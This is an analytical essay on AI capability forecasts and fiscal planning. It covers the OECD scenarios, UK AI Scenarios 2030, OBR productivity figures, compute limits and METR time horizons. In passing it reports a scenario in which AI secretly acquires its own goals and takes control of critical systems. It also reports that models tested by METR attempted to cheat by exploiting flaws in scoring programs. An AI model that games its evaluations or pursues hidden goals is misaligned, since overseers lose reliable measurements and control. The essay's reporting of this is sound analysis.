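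Governments can justify cheap measures that would help in every scenario, such as better tests of AI, without knowing how likely each scenario is. Expensive measures need at least a rough probability. Suppose a retraining system costs €1 billion and would prevent €20 billion of losses, but only if progress accelerates. It is worth building if the chance of acceleration is above 5 percent. The paper's term "plausible" could mean 1 percent or 40 percent, so a finance minister couldn't use it to decide whether to build the system.

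Because the OECD paper doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios, users can also choose whichever one suits them. A treasury that wants to keep its debt projections unchanged can plan for slow progress, and a ministry that wants a larger AI budget can plan for acceleration. Both can cite the paper without explaining why they ignored the other scenarios.

When Hobbs and colleagues asked experts what performance to expect in 2030, the answers matched "progress slows" and "progress continues". A reader could reasonably assign most of the probability to those two paths, though the paper does not report how many interviewees chose each. The published interview questions cover what the experts expect and why, but not how likely they think each outcome is.

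Other researchers have obtained such figures, including Karger and colleagues in their survey of economists. In a pilot study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median was 20 percent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 percent among generalists with strong forecasting records. That gap supports Hobbs and colleagues' worry about a single number, but publishing a table of each expert's probabilities would have been better than publishing none. It would have preserved the disagreement and still let a minister see whether most of the estimates were above or below 5 percent.

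### From capabilities to the economy

The paper contains no estimates of growth, employment or public finances. It presents its four scenarios as "a baseline for analysing future developments and their potential impacts", but they are not a baseline in the budgetary sense because none is a central case. The paper also has less official standing than a budget forecast because it gives its authors' views, not those of the OECD or its member countries.

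The OECD's scenarios still help show what official economic projections assume about AI progress. In "progress stalls", AI stops improving while firms continue to adopt it and build applications. Fixed-capability assessments rest on the same assumption. A budget office that projects wider use of today's AI but no better models has in effect chosen the lowest of the four scenarios as its central case, even though the experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted mostly expected more progress.

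The OECD has done some of the work needed to connect the four paths to the economy. Its productivity estimates include cases with "expanded AI capabilities", but those cases do not correspond to the four paths. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) links the nine indicators to occupations and finds that some jobs are most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robots. An economist could put each path's 2030 scores into that measure to see which occupations become exposed, and when.

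### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out on the same day as the OECD paper. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The report reproduces the four scenarios in shortened form, without the indicator scores or the curves, and, like the OECD paper, treats all of them as plausible.

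The agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine people for the OECD paper, including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the Safety Report. Members of his writing team also commented on the paper.

The Safety Report's own projection starts from the inputs to AI: computing power, training methods and data. It finds that all three could keep growing exponentially until about 2030 if companies keep investing, but that there is "little expert consensus" on how this growth will affect capabilities. The summary projects that training compute will grow 125-fold by 2030, while the main text projects roughly 3,000-fold growth. At the stated rate of five times a year, those figures correspond to about three and five years of growth.

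For software, the report uses the stricter standard of 80 percent success, at which AI could complete 30-minute tasks. If that task length keeps doubling every seven months, it reaches several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. "Several days" probably understates the trend. Starting from GPT-5's 26 minutes, the task length would reach about 135 hours by mid-2030, which is about 17 working days, or just under six days of work around the clock.

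The report gives several reasons for caution about this trend. Test tasks differ from real projects, and even 80 percent success is probably too low for many professional uses. Progress in software and mathematics may not carry over to fields where answers are hard to check. Adoption also takes time. Medical AI that matches doctors in research settings often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training before hospitals use it widely.

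Governments could therefore underestimate new capabilities or overreact to advances that have little practical effect, so the report recommends contingency plans for several scenarios. Some of its descriptions of AI are already out of date. In February it judged reliable automation of long or complex tasks "infeasible" for now, citing a limit of just over two hours for software tasks at 50 percent success. To address this problem, the Transformer article *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* had already introduced shorter "Key Updates" between the annual editions.

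## The UK government's AI Scenarios 2030

Four months after the OECD paper came out, the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers and departments on scientific evidence, published *AI Scenarios 2030*, dated 15 June 2026. It is meant to be a "shared baseline" for long-term planning across departments, but unlike a budget baseline, it has no central case. It sets out five scenarios, each with a stated level of AI capability, which makes it an explicit-trajectory assessment. It also describes the economy in each scenario, which the OECD paper does not do for its four paths.

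### Six uncertainties and three trajectories

GO-Science and two other government bodies built the scenarios from six questions that matter a great deal for AI's future and that nobody can answer with confidence:

- Capability: how fast does AI improve, and at which tasks does it match people?
- Distribution and model access: how many companies and countries have the best models, and who can afford them?
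- Security: does AI do what its operators intend, and how much harm do criminals and hostile states do with it?
- Adoption: how widely do people use AI, and how much do they let it do alone?
- Labour displacement: does AI mainly help workers or replace them?
- Global cooperation: do countries agree on rules for AI, or race each other?

Each answer gets a score from 1 to 5, with 1 and 5 representing the most extreme outcomes that seemed plausible for 2030. The scenarios use only capability scores of 1, 3 and 5. An annex describes the AI at each of these levels as a "trajectory", so that a department can also use the capability descriptions alone.

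| AI in 2030 | Trajectory 1: progress slows | Trajectory 2: progress continues | Trajectory 3: progress takes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with people | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | Matches an average person at most cognitive tasks | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Length of task | Days, in fields such as software | A month or longer, under general direction | Any length |
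| New ideas | Supports discoveries but is weak at novel insight | Contributes important insights to major advances | Produces decades of breakthroughs in a few years |
| Learning on the job | Basic, and skills fade | Improves through stored knowledge and regular retraining | Continuous |
| AI research | Speeds it up | Automates much of it, with diminishing returns | Automates it, and each generation quickly improves the next |
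| Robots | Repetitive factory work | Some work around people, mostly in industry | Complex work in changing surroundings |

The other five scores separate the scenarios that share a trajectory. A high security score means safer AI, and a high displacement score means more lost jobs.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
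| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In the Slow Burn scenario, AI remains a limited assistant and has little effect on the economy. In Open Frontier, AI is no more capable, but anyone can download models nearly as good as the best, so businesses and criminals both use them heavily. Take-Off ends with AI that has secretly acquired its own goals and controls critical systems.

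### No plateau

Even the lowest capability score represents AI systems "substantially more capable than those available today". In both slow scenarios, progress continues until 2028 and then slows. In Slow Burn, it slows because of a shortage of computing power and specialised data and the limits of current model designs. In Open Frontier, it slows because conflict disrupts the supply of chips. None of the scenarios matches the "progress stalls" path of Hobbs and colleagues, in which AI in 2030 closely resembles the best AI of 2025.

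Leaving out a plateau in AI capabilities was a reasonable judgement in June 2026, and the stronger models released since then support it. But without a scenario that assumes a plateau, as fixed-capability assessments do, a department's economists cannot use the set to find out how much its plans depend on AI improving further. They would have to write a sixth scenario, in which firms spend four years learning to use the models of 2026.

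The middle trajectory may also be cautious, at least for software. METR put the time horizon at about 12 hours in February 2026. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach a month of working time in spring 2028, well before 2030. The UK government says its trajectories do not simply extend any single benchmark.

### One level of AI, two economies

The economies in the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have little in common, even though the two scenarios describe AI's abilities in almost the same words. In both, AI can automate most of what a remote worker does.

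| | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Several US companies | Two US companies |
| Cost of using AI | Scarce computing power forces firms to ration it | Much cheaper than hiring a person for the same job |
| Firms using AI | About half | Most |
| What people still do | Review work, deal with clients, set strategy | Approve major decisions, and overrule AI less and less |
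| Unemployment | Stable | At recession levels |
| Pay | Real wages grow as fast as in the 2000s | Many displaced workers accept less |
| Growth | A boom | Lower |

In Augmented Growth, law, habit and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Firms use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff, workers earn more, and their spending creates jobs in industries that AI hardly affects, such as restaurants and construction. In Transformation Economy, firms use AI to replace people who can work remotely, and only half of those people find another job. They spend less, while much of the profit goes to American AI companies. These losses cancel nearly all the growth that such capable AI would otherwise bring.

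So the economy that uses more AI grows more slowly, whereas in Britain's budget forecasts wider adoption raises growth. This could happen, but Take-Off shows that it depends heavily on assumptions about spending. Displacement is even worse in that scenario, and again only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. Yet growth matches the post-war boom, because wealthy owners buy luxury goods and companies invest heavily. Profits should leave Britain in Take-Off as well, since an American partnership controls the leading models. The difference in AI capability doesn't obviously explain why investment and spending by the rich make up for the job losses in one scenario but not the other.

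Part of the slump in Transformation Economy also comes from the exclusion of any policy response by the UK government. The scenarios leave this out so that departments can add their own responses and see what changes. Faced with falling prices and mass unemployment, a real government would probably spend more and the Bank of England would cut interest rates.

The scenarios contain hardly any numbers. In Augmented Growth, the economy could expand by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9 percent a year. Elsewhere the scenarios use adjectives, and use them inconsistently. The boost to growth in Slow Burn is "minimal" in the summary and "modest" in the table of economic assumptions. In Open Frontier, it is "modest" in the summary and "considerable" in the table. Unemployment at "recession-era levels" could mean the roughly 8 percent Britain reached after the 2008 crisis or the nearly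 12 percent of the mid-1980s.

### Capable AI that few people use

The UK government treats the likelihood of each scenario as out of scope, so its scenarios have the same drawback as the OECD's for anyone weighing an expensive policy. The scenarios also generally share an assumption more particular to this exercise, that more capable AI will be used more because better models are more reliable and people trust them more. The lowest adoption score in any scenario with a capability score of 3 or above is 4.

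AI Scenarios 2030 says that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption if access were restricted or if organisations, laws and culture slowed its uptake. It also lists the conditions for its high-adoption scenarios: AI becomes much cheaper than a person for the same job, investment in computing power accelerates, Britain keeps its access to foreign models, and neither regulation nor a public backlash stops firms from using them. If one of these conditions fails, AI could match people at most office work while the economy barely changes.

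No scenario combines highly capable AI with low use, although many economists would consider this one of the more likely outcomes. The IMF's workshop gave a version of it to half of its groups. The earlier UK set also included such a scenario, with the top score for capability and only 2 for use, but the update dropped it.

### How the 2023 scenarios aged

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) gives a rare chance to check this kind of work against events. GO-Science wrote it quickly in 2023, with contributions from more than 70 experts, to inform the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November, and published it in April 2025. GO-Science began with five uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gives 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and interesting.

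Each scenario included turning points for 2025, but the scenarios were not made public until a third of that year had passed. The right-hand column draws on the UK government's account in the 2026 set.

| 2023 scenario | Turning point expected in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Investors pull out and cause a brief financial crisis | Outside funding for AI companies more than tripled |
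| AI Disrupts the Workforce | A shortage of data centres pushes developers towards narrow, specialised AI | General-purpose models kept improving and began to work as agents |
| AI "Wild West" | Authoritarian states' AI products sell around the world | China took the lead in models that anyone can download |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | A chip shortage leads open-source developers to build systems that need less computing power | The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model trained at a fraction of its Western rivals' cost |
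| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A new model design keeps progress fast | New training methods, which taught models to reason before answering, kept progress fast |

The scenarios were mostly right about who would build AI, but the idea that progress might soon falter has held up badly. In AI Disappoints, the AI of 2030 still struggles with complex reasoning and usually needs close supervision. Models had passed that level by early 2026. In the most advanced of the five scenarios, AI could work on one task for days or weeks as 2030 approached, and in June 2026 the UK government already saw early signs of AI doing software tasks that last weeks. Adoption was also faster than GO-Science expected. Its evidence chapter noted that visits to ChatGPT's website had fallen for three months running in 2023, but by October 2025 the service had 800 million weekly users.

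Some of the expected obstacles have moved to later dates. The 2023 scenarios cited an estimate that developers might run out of high-quality text by 2026, while AI Scenarios 2030 says public text may run out before 2030. The earlier set included a market crash in 2025, and both slow scenarios in the new set have a market correction in 2028 instead. The earlier set also treated AI that rapidly improves itself as a "wildcard", possible but unlikely by 2030, and such AI now drives one of the five main scenarios. This record gives little reason to trust the new dates, although it doesn't prove them wrong, and data and money could still run short.

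The scoring scale also changed between the two sets of scenarios. The lowest capability score described AI that responds to requests and needs human oversight in 2023, but AI that automates many digital tasks in 2026. The "Wild West" scenario scored 3 for capability and its successor, Open Frontier, scores 1, although the AI in Open Frontier is far more capable. Comparing only the scores would therefore give the false impression that the government had lowered its expectations.

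The 2026 scenarios keep all five of the earlier uncertainties, with small changes, and add a sixth by separating labour displacement from adoption. This separation is an improvement because firms can use a lot of AI without dismissing anyone, as in Augmented Growth. The update also corrected an implausible combination in AI Disrupts the Workforce, which had widespread job losses but scored only 3 for AI use. Its replacement, Transformation Economy, scores 5. Augmented Growth is new. In 2023 GO-Science deliberately left out any largely favourable future because most of its experts thought reaching one would require government action.

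### Novel insight and the mathematics of 2026

The new lower limit may already be too low. In Trajectory 1, AI in 2030 outperforms experts in software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation, but it remains poor at producing novel insights and cannot make breakthroughs on its own. AI does not far outperform experts in mathematics until Trajectory 2.

Yet by late 2026 AI had solved famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, which normally takes new ideas. The UK government's own evidence review had already noted early signs that AI was getting better at producing original insights.

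A serious argument in defence of Trajectory 1 is that mathematics is unusual because a computer can check a proof. The UK government and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both warn that gains in such fields may not carry over to work that is hard to check, such as forming hypotheses or designing experiments. Proving theorems does not show that AI can decide which drug to test next or negotiate a contract. The trajectory's other limits, on strategic thinking, building relationships and sensitive judgements, may well last until 2030, but its blanket statement about novel insight is much harder to defend.

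Slow Burn's economic story is less vulnerable to evidence that AI has become more insightful. Firms in the scenario restrict AI mainly because it is unreliable, because nobody knows who is liable for its mistakes, and because many voters dislike it. All of that could remain true of an AI that proves theorems. A department that wants a low-growth scenario can keep Slow Burn's barriers to adoption and rewrite its paragraph on capability.

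### Use by departments

The UK government recommends three exercises. Officials can choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that lead there, test a policy in each scenario, or ask how a sudden shock would affect it. For example, a plan to train more junior accountants would work in Augmented Growth if the trainees learned to direct AI, but the courses would not lead to jobs in Transformation Economy, where entry-level recruitment has collapsed in many professions. Officials might then favour shorter courses that teach skills other employers also want.

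According to the foreword, departments across government have used the earlier scenarios to test policies, but the only named example is the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the new set for a study of AI's effects on the health and care system. A dozen other departments and bodies, including the Treasury, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, took part in the workshops that produced the scenarios, though this doesn't show that they have used them for planning.

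The health department changed the framework by assuming that AI will be highly capable. It reasoned that advanced AI will exist anyway, so the question for health and care is how Britain deploys, governs and profits from it. It therefore kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended each further into the future, and dropped both slow scenarios. Then it interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and AI specialists to find out whether the resulting scenarios were credible, and looked at how each would affect patients, staff and fairness.

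This is a sensible way to look for problems that advanced AI would cause, but it cannot show what happens if a plan relies on advanced AI and the technology arrives late. For example, if hospitals trained fewer radiologists because they expected machines to read most scans, the Slow Burn scenario would expose the danger. The "shared baseline" is also no longer fully shared, because one of the largest departments has fixed the answer to the first of the six questions.

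### The budget numbers

The Treasury does not make its own official estimate of AI's effect on the economy. In July 2025, an MP asked whether the Treasury's long-term fiscal modelling included AI. The Treasury minister Emma Reynolds (2025), in *Fiscal Policy*, referred to the productivity assumption of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). Another MP wanted the Treasury to request a scenario with faster productivity growth from AI. Reynolds (2025), in *Economic Situation*, replied that all such judgements were for the OBR. The 2026 scenarios do not list the OBR among the bodies and experts they credit.

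In October 2026 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) published its first five-year forecast since the scenarios came out. It left its figure for medium-term growth in total factor productivity unchanged from March, although better AI would affect the budget mostly through that figure. The OBR may have considered the scenarios and decided that they gave no reason for a change.

The UK government and the OBR seem to disagree about AI's importance. One of the government's key findings is that AI is expected to become "the main source of the UK's continued productivity growth". In the OBR's forecast of November 2025, AI supplied 0.2 of the 1.0 percentage points of productivity growth in the fifth year. To be the main source, it would have to supply more than 0.5 points, unless growth from other sources weakened. The October outlook estimates that productivity growth half a point above the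 forecast could cut borrowing by £50 billion. At that rate, an extra 0.3 points from AI could cut borrowing by about £30 billion, twice the £15 billion margin by which the government is on course to meet its main fiscal rule.

In evidence to the Lords Economic Affairs Committee in July (transcribed in *OBR*, 2026), David Miles of the OBR estimated that holding debt near its present level would take productivity growth of roughly 2.2 percent a year, well above the 1.4 percent in the OBR's central path. Governments would also have to not spend all the proceeds. The Augmented Growth scenario could meet the productivity requirement. If output grew by 2.9 percent a year, productivity growth would exceed 2.2 percent as long as total hours worked grew by less than about 0.7 percent. The Transformation Economy scenario has the same AI but also falling revenue from taxes on wages and a rising welfare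 bill, so its debt would probably climb faster than in the OBR's central path.

The separate exercises most need to be combined on health spending. The OBR expects this spending to reach 13 percent of output by the 2070s, partly because productivity in health care tends to lag behind the rest of the economy. If an ageing population were the only cost pressure, it would reach 9 percent. Miles told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee that AI might close the productivity gap, and called the potential savings substantial. The health department has already described three futures in which AI is capable enough to close it. A joint exercise could estimate how much of the four-point difference AI would save in each future.

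## Forecasts from trends in computing power and test scores

The Congressional Budget Office projects productivity largely by extending the average of the past 25 years. Productivity has grown by a percent or two a year for decades, so this method produces a future much like the past. Forecasters who specialise in AI also extend trends, but they use the amount of computation used to train models and the models' test scores. The US Council of Economic Advisers puts growth in training compute at fourfold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at fivefold. At those rates, training compute would grow by a factor of 256 to 625 in four more years. A trend this steep runs into physical and financial limits much sooner than a slow one, so forecasters need a reason to expect it to continue.

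### Computing power and its limits

Developers expect larger training runs to produce better models because of scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many smaller runs. One well-known example comes from experiments that DeepMind published in 2022 and Epoch AI re-analysed in 2024. In rounded form, it is

prediction error = floor + A ÷ (model size)^0.35 + B ÷ (amount of training text)^0.37.

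The error measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A and B are constants, and no model can get below the floor because text is partly unpredictable. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of text. With a hundred times as much compute, a developer can train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text, which cuts the error above the floor by a little over half. If compute grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase takes just under three years.

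If developers run out of new text, the last term stops shrinking, however large the model is. They can partly avoid this by having models practise on problems with checkable answers, which creates new training material. The formula doesn't cover that kind of training, although much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from it. There is also no formula for converting prediction error into the ability to do a job. Trends in compute are therefore more useful for judging how long progress can continue at its current pace than for predicting what a future model will do.

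Chip supply suggests that the largest training runs cannot keep growing at their present pace for very long. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year while supply grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of supply doubles every year. If the largest run used 2 percent of the supply in 2026, the largest run in 2030 would need 32 percent, and growth would have to slow soon afterwards.

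Electricity and money set similar limits. If chips do 40 percent more calculation per unit of energy and per dollar each year, a developer whose training compute grows fivefold a year needs about 3.6 times as much power and money every year. Epoch AI put the largest operating AI data centre at 946 megawatts in September 2026. After two years of growth at that rate, a data centre of that size would need about 12 gigawatts, roughly a third of Britain's average electricity use. The cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion today to about $160 billion in four years. Developers can put off the power problem by training for longer or across several sites, and better methods get more out of the same chips. But compute growth will probably slow around 2030, well before many official projections end.

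### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test is useful for only a few years, because models eventually get nearly everything right. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 tests, or benchmarks, into one scale. Its statistical model borrows from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. In simplified form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

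The calculation gives each model a capability value and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, choosing the values that best fit all the recorded results. As Epoch AI explained when it introduced the index, models count as more capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as more difficult if capable models do badly on them. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as results from other models link those benchmarks.

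On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 136 on the index would score 20 percent, one at 150 would score 50 percent, one at 164 80 percent and one at 178 94 percent. Each model is 14 index points above the last, about a year of progress at the recent rate. The benchmark score rises by 30 percentage points in each of the first two years and by 14 in the third, although the index rises steadily.

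Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, more than five months ahead of the trend. Adding 14 points a year to GPT-5's score of 150 gives 167.5 for that month.

The index's units are arbitrary, however. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5. The forum post *General capability* compares the index with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Researchers also design new benchmarks around what current models can and cannot do, which affects the shape of the curve. A straight line on the index is therefore poor evidence that AI becomes more useful at a steady rate. The ranking of models is more trustworthy, and so are large changes in pace. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using such changes to detect AI speeding up its own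 development.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon, usually given at 50 percent success, has more intuitive units. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it. To measure a task's length, METR usually pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do it as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If two people take one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

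The AI attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and METR then fits a curve that can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × log₂(horizon ÷ task length))).

The number *s* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50 percent. With a horizon of four hours and an *s* of 0.6, the AI completes 77 percent of one-hour tasks and 23 percent of 16-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80 percent success is about 48 minutes.

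The curve averages over tasks, some of which suit AI much better than others. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long AI works on them, since AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person.

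### The latest estimates

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours two and a half months later. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks hard enough to show where the model starts to fail. When METR (2026) enlarged its test set in January, it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks.

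By June, the treatment of cheating mattered more than anything the model did honestly. METR (2026) obtained three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

| How METR scores attempts to cheat | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

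METR considered none of these measurements robust. Ordinary choices in the analysis also matter more at this level. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent but affected older models less.

Kinniment and colleagues responded in November 2026 with a new version of the test, which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays reporting by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can finish keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

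### An extrapolation to December 2030

Extending the trend requires a starting horizon, a doubling time and the number of months:

future horizon = starting horizon × 2^(months ÷ doubling time)

December 2030 is 58 months after February 2026. The table uses two starting points, 12 hours in February 2026 and a 40-hour week in November 2026, and counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Starting point | Doubling time | Horizon in December 2030 | Horizon passes one working year |
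|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, February 2026 | 7 months | 3,700 hours | mid-2030 |
| 12 hours, February 2026 | 4 months | 280,000 hours | mid-2028 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 7 months | 5,100 hours | early 2030 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 4 months | 195,000 hours | autumn 2028 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 500,000 hours | mid-2028 |

The doubling time matters far more than the starting point. Changing it from seven months to four raises the first result 75-fold, while using the newer starting point changes either result by less than 40 percent. If METR's estimate of the current horizon is wrong by a factor of two, every later date moves by one doubling time, which is at most seven months here. Even the interval for Opus 4.6, which spans a factor of 12, corresponds to a difference of only 15 to 25 months.

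The forecasts look much closer together when stated as dates rather than task lengths. In every row of the table, AI can do a year-long software task with a 50% success rate under test conditions by some point between 2028 and the end of 2030. That is still a big difference for someone planning a two-year training course, but they can plan around it, which they could not do with task lengths ranging from 3,700 to 280,000 hours.

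The largest figures are probably meaningless. METR defines a task as a coherent piece of work that people cannot easily split up, so a thousand one-hour problems are not a thousand-hour task. One person would need 140 years to work 280,000 hours, so only a large team could do a project of that size, and the team would have to split it up. Nobody could time the human attempts either. It would be more honest to stop the curve at a few years of work, much as Hobbs and colleagues stopped theirs at a month.

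### How earlier forecasts turned out

Progress has recently been mostly faster than past trends implied. In January 2026, Cotra forecast what the longest horizon would be at the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, but she set her median at 24 because progress seemed to be speeding up. She gave a 20 percent chance that the figure would exceed about 40 hours. By early March she considered the forecast much too conservative, since Opus 4.6 had already reached half her median. A horizon of one working week in November is at the top of her range, although METR had changed the test by then.

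Another forecast, of the length of tasks that models can do without first writing out their reasoning, failed even faster. Researchers using data up to April 2026 had a median prediction that this time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would be about 30 minutes at the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* already puts that model's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes, so even the lowest estimate is above the prediction for 2028.

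Expectations have also been too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls reasonable arguments for expecting very fast progress that year, possibly including an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over a quarter of that. The same post gives the horizon's doubling time as about 210 days over the longer history, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Assuming in 2024 that the old rate would hold would have been too cautious, but so far it has been safer to expect a moderate acceleration than a sudden jump.

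These few cases are a biased sample, because people are more likely to write about a forecast that surprised them. They still suggest that an official body that adopted the slow, seven-month trend in 2026 would be making a cautious assumption.

### The AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, already tracks capabilities this way. In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, it estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. Models completed half of the institute's apprentice-level tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. If the eight-month doubling continued until December 2030, models could complete tasks about 180 times as long.

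The institute also estimates that GPT-6 Astra's horizon without written reasoning is 30 minutes for mathematics alone, which agrees with the independent estimate. Part of the British state therefore measures how quickly AI is improving, while the budget forecast on which the Treasury relies does not project how AI's capabilities will change. The institute's trends concern security more than the economy, but a fiscal forecaster could at least use them to check whether "the AI of today" is still a sensible assumption a year later.

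### Objections to the trend lines

Some critics doubt the measurements themselves. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth was less impressive than it looked. This cannot explain the recent growth, because the best models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025 and tasks longer than that get steadily harder.

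ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how METR handled the times people took to complete tasks. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raises them by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, which is reassuring because an extrapolation depends mostly on the doubling time. One possible bias that remains untested is that METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and the published trend less steep than the true one.

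Saturated tests are a more practical problem. When models pass nearly every task, evaluators have to rely on other evidence. METR (2026) relied mainly on one machine-learning exercise and information from Anthropic when it judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a "substantial step above" an earlier model on checkable tasks. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Adding longer tasks makes the tests useful again for a while, but timing a skilled person on a three-month task is very expensive.

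The most serious objection is that the tests are too tidy. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people usually take METR's widely shared chart to imply that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. But METR itself has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. METR's November update included work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI tests for METR's staff, who found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

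Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap using data that OpenAI and Google released about their own research work. He converts each model's index score into an estimated time horizon and compares it with the same model's time horizon on real work inside the company. At 80 percent success, the estimate is 33 times the real horizon at OpenAI and 41 times the real horizon at Google. For the best model available in September, the estimate is 26.7 hours, but his comparison implies about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI.

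If the 33-fold gap stays constant, real work would trail the test results by about five doublings, which is 20 months at the fast pace or three years at the slow one. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations, but four months of data from one company cannot settle this. The comparison also relies on horizons inferred from index scores, and, as Naam discusses, some real requests may be impossible for anyone. Still, his data come from actual work, and forecasters who ignore them assume that progress on tests carries over fully to such work.

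Trends can also change. METR fits an exponential curve because straight lines and curves that shoot up to infinity matched the data to March 2025 much worse. It rejects an S-shaped curve, which flattens out, because it has seen no slowdown and because tiny differences in early data would change the predicted ceiling enormously. The second reason is also a reason to doubt confident forecasts in either direction. If an S-curve looks exponential until it flattens, a good fit to past data can't rule out a slowdown next year.

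A slowdown has a plausible cause. Part of the acceleration since 2024 came from companies putting a growing share of their compute into training by trial and error. That share cannot keep rising once it is large, and progress will then have to depend on total compute again. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months until the end of 2027 and every seven months after that, it reaches about 17,000 hours in December 2030, far below the 500,000 hours of the unbroken trend. AI might instead speed up its own development. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November suggesting that AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Forecasters would do better to publish several doubling times, with a probability for each, than a single trend line.

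### Longer tasks and actual work

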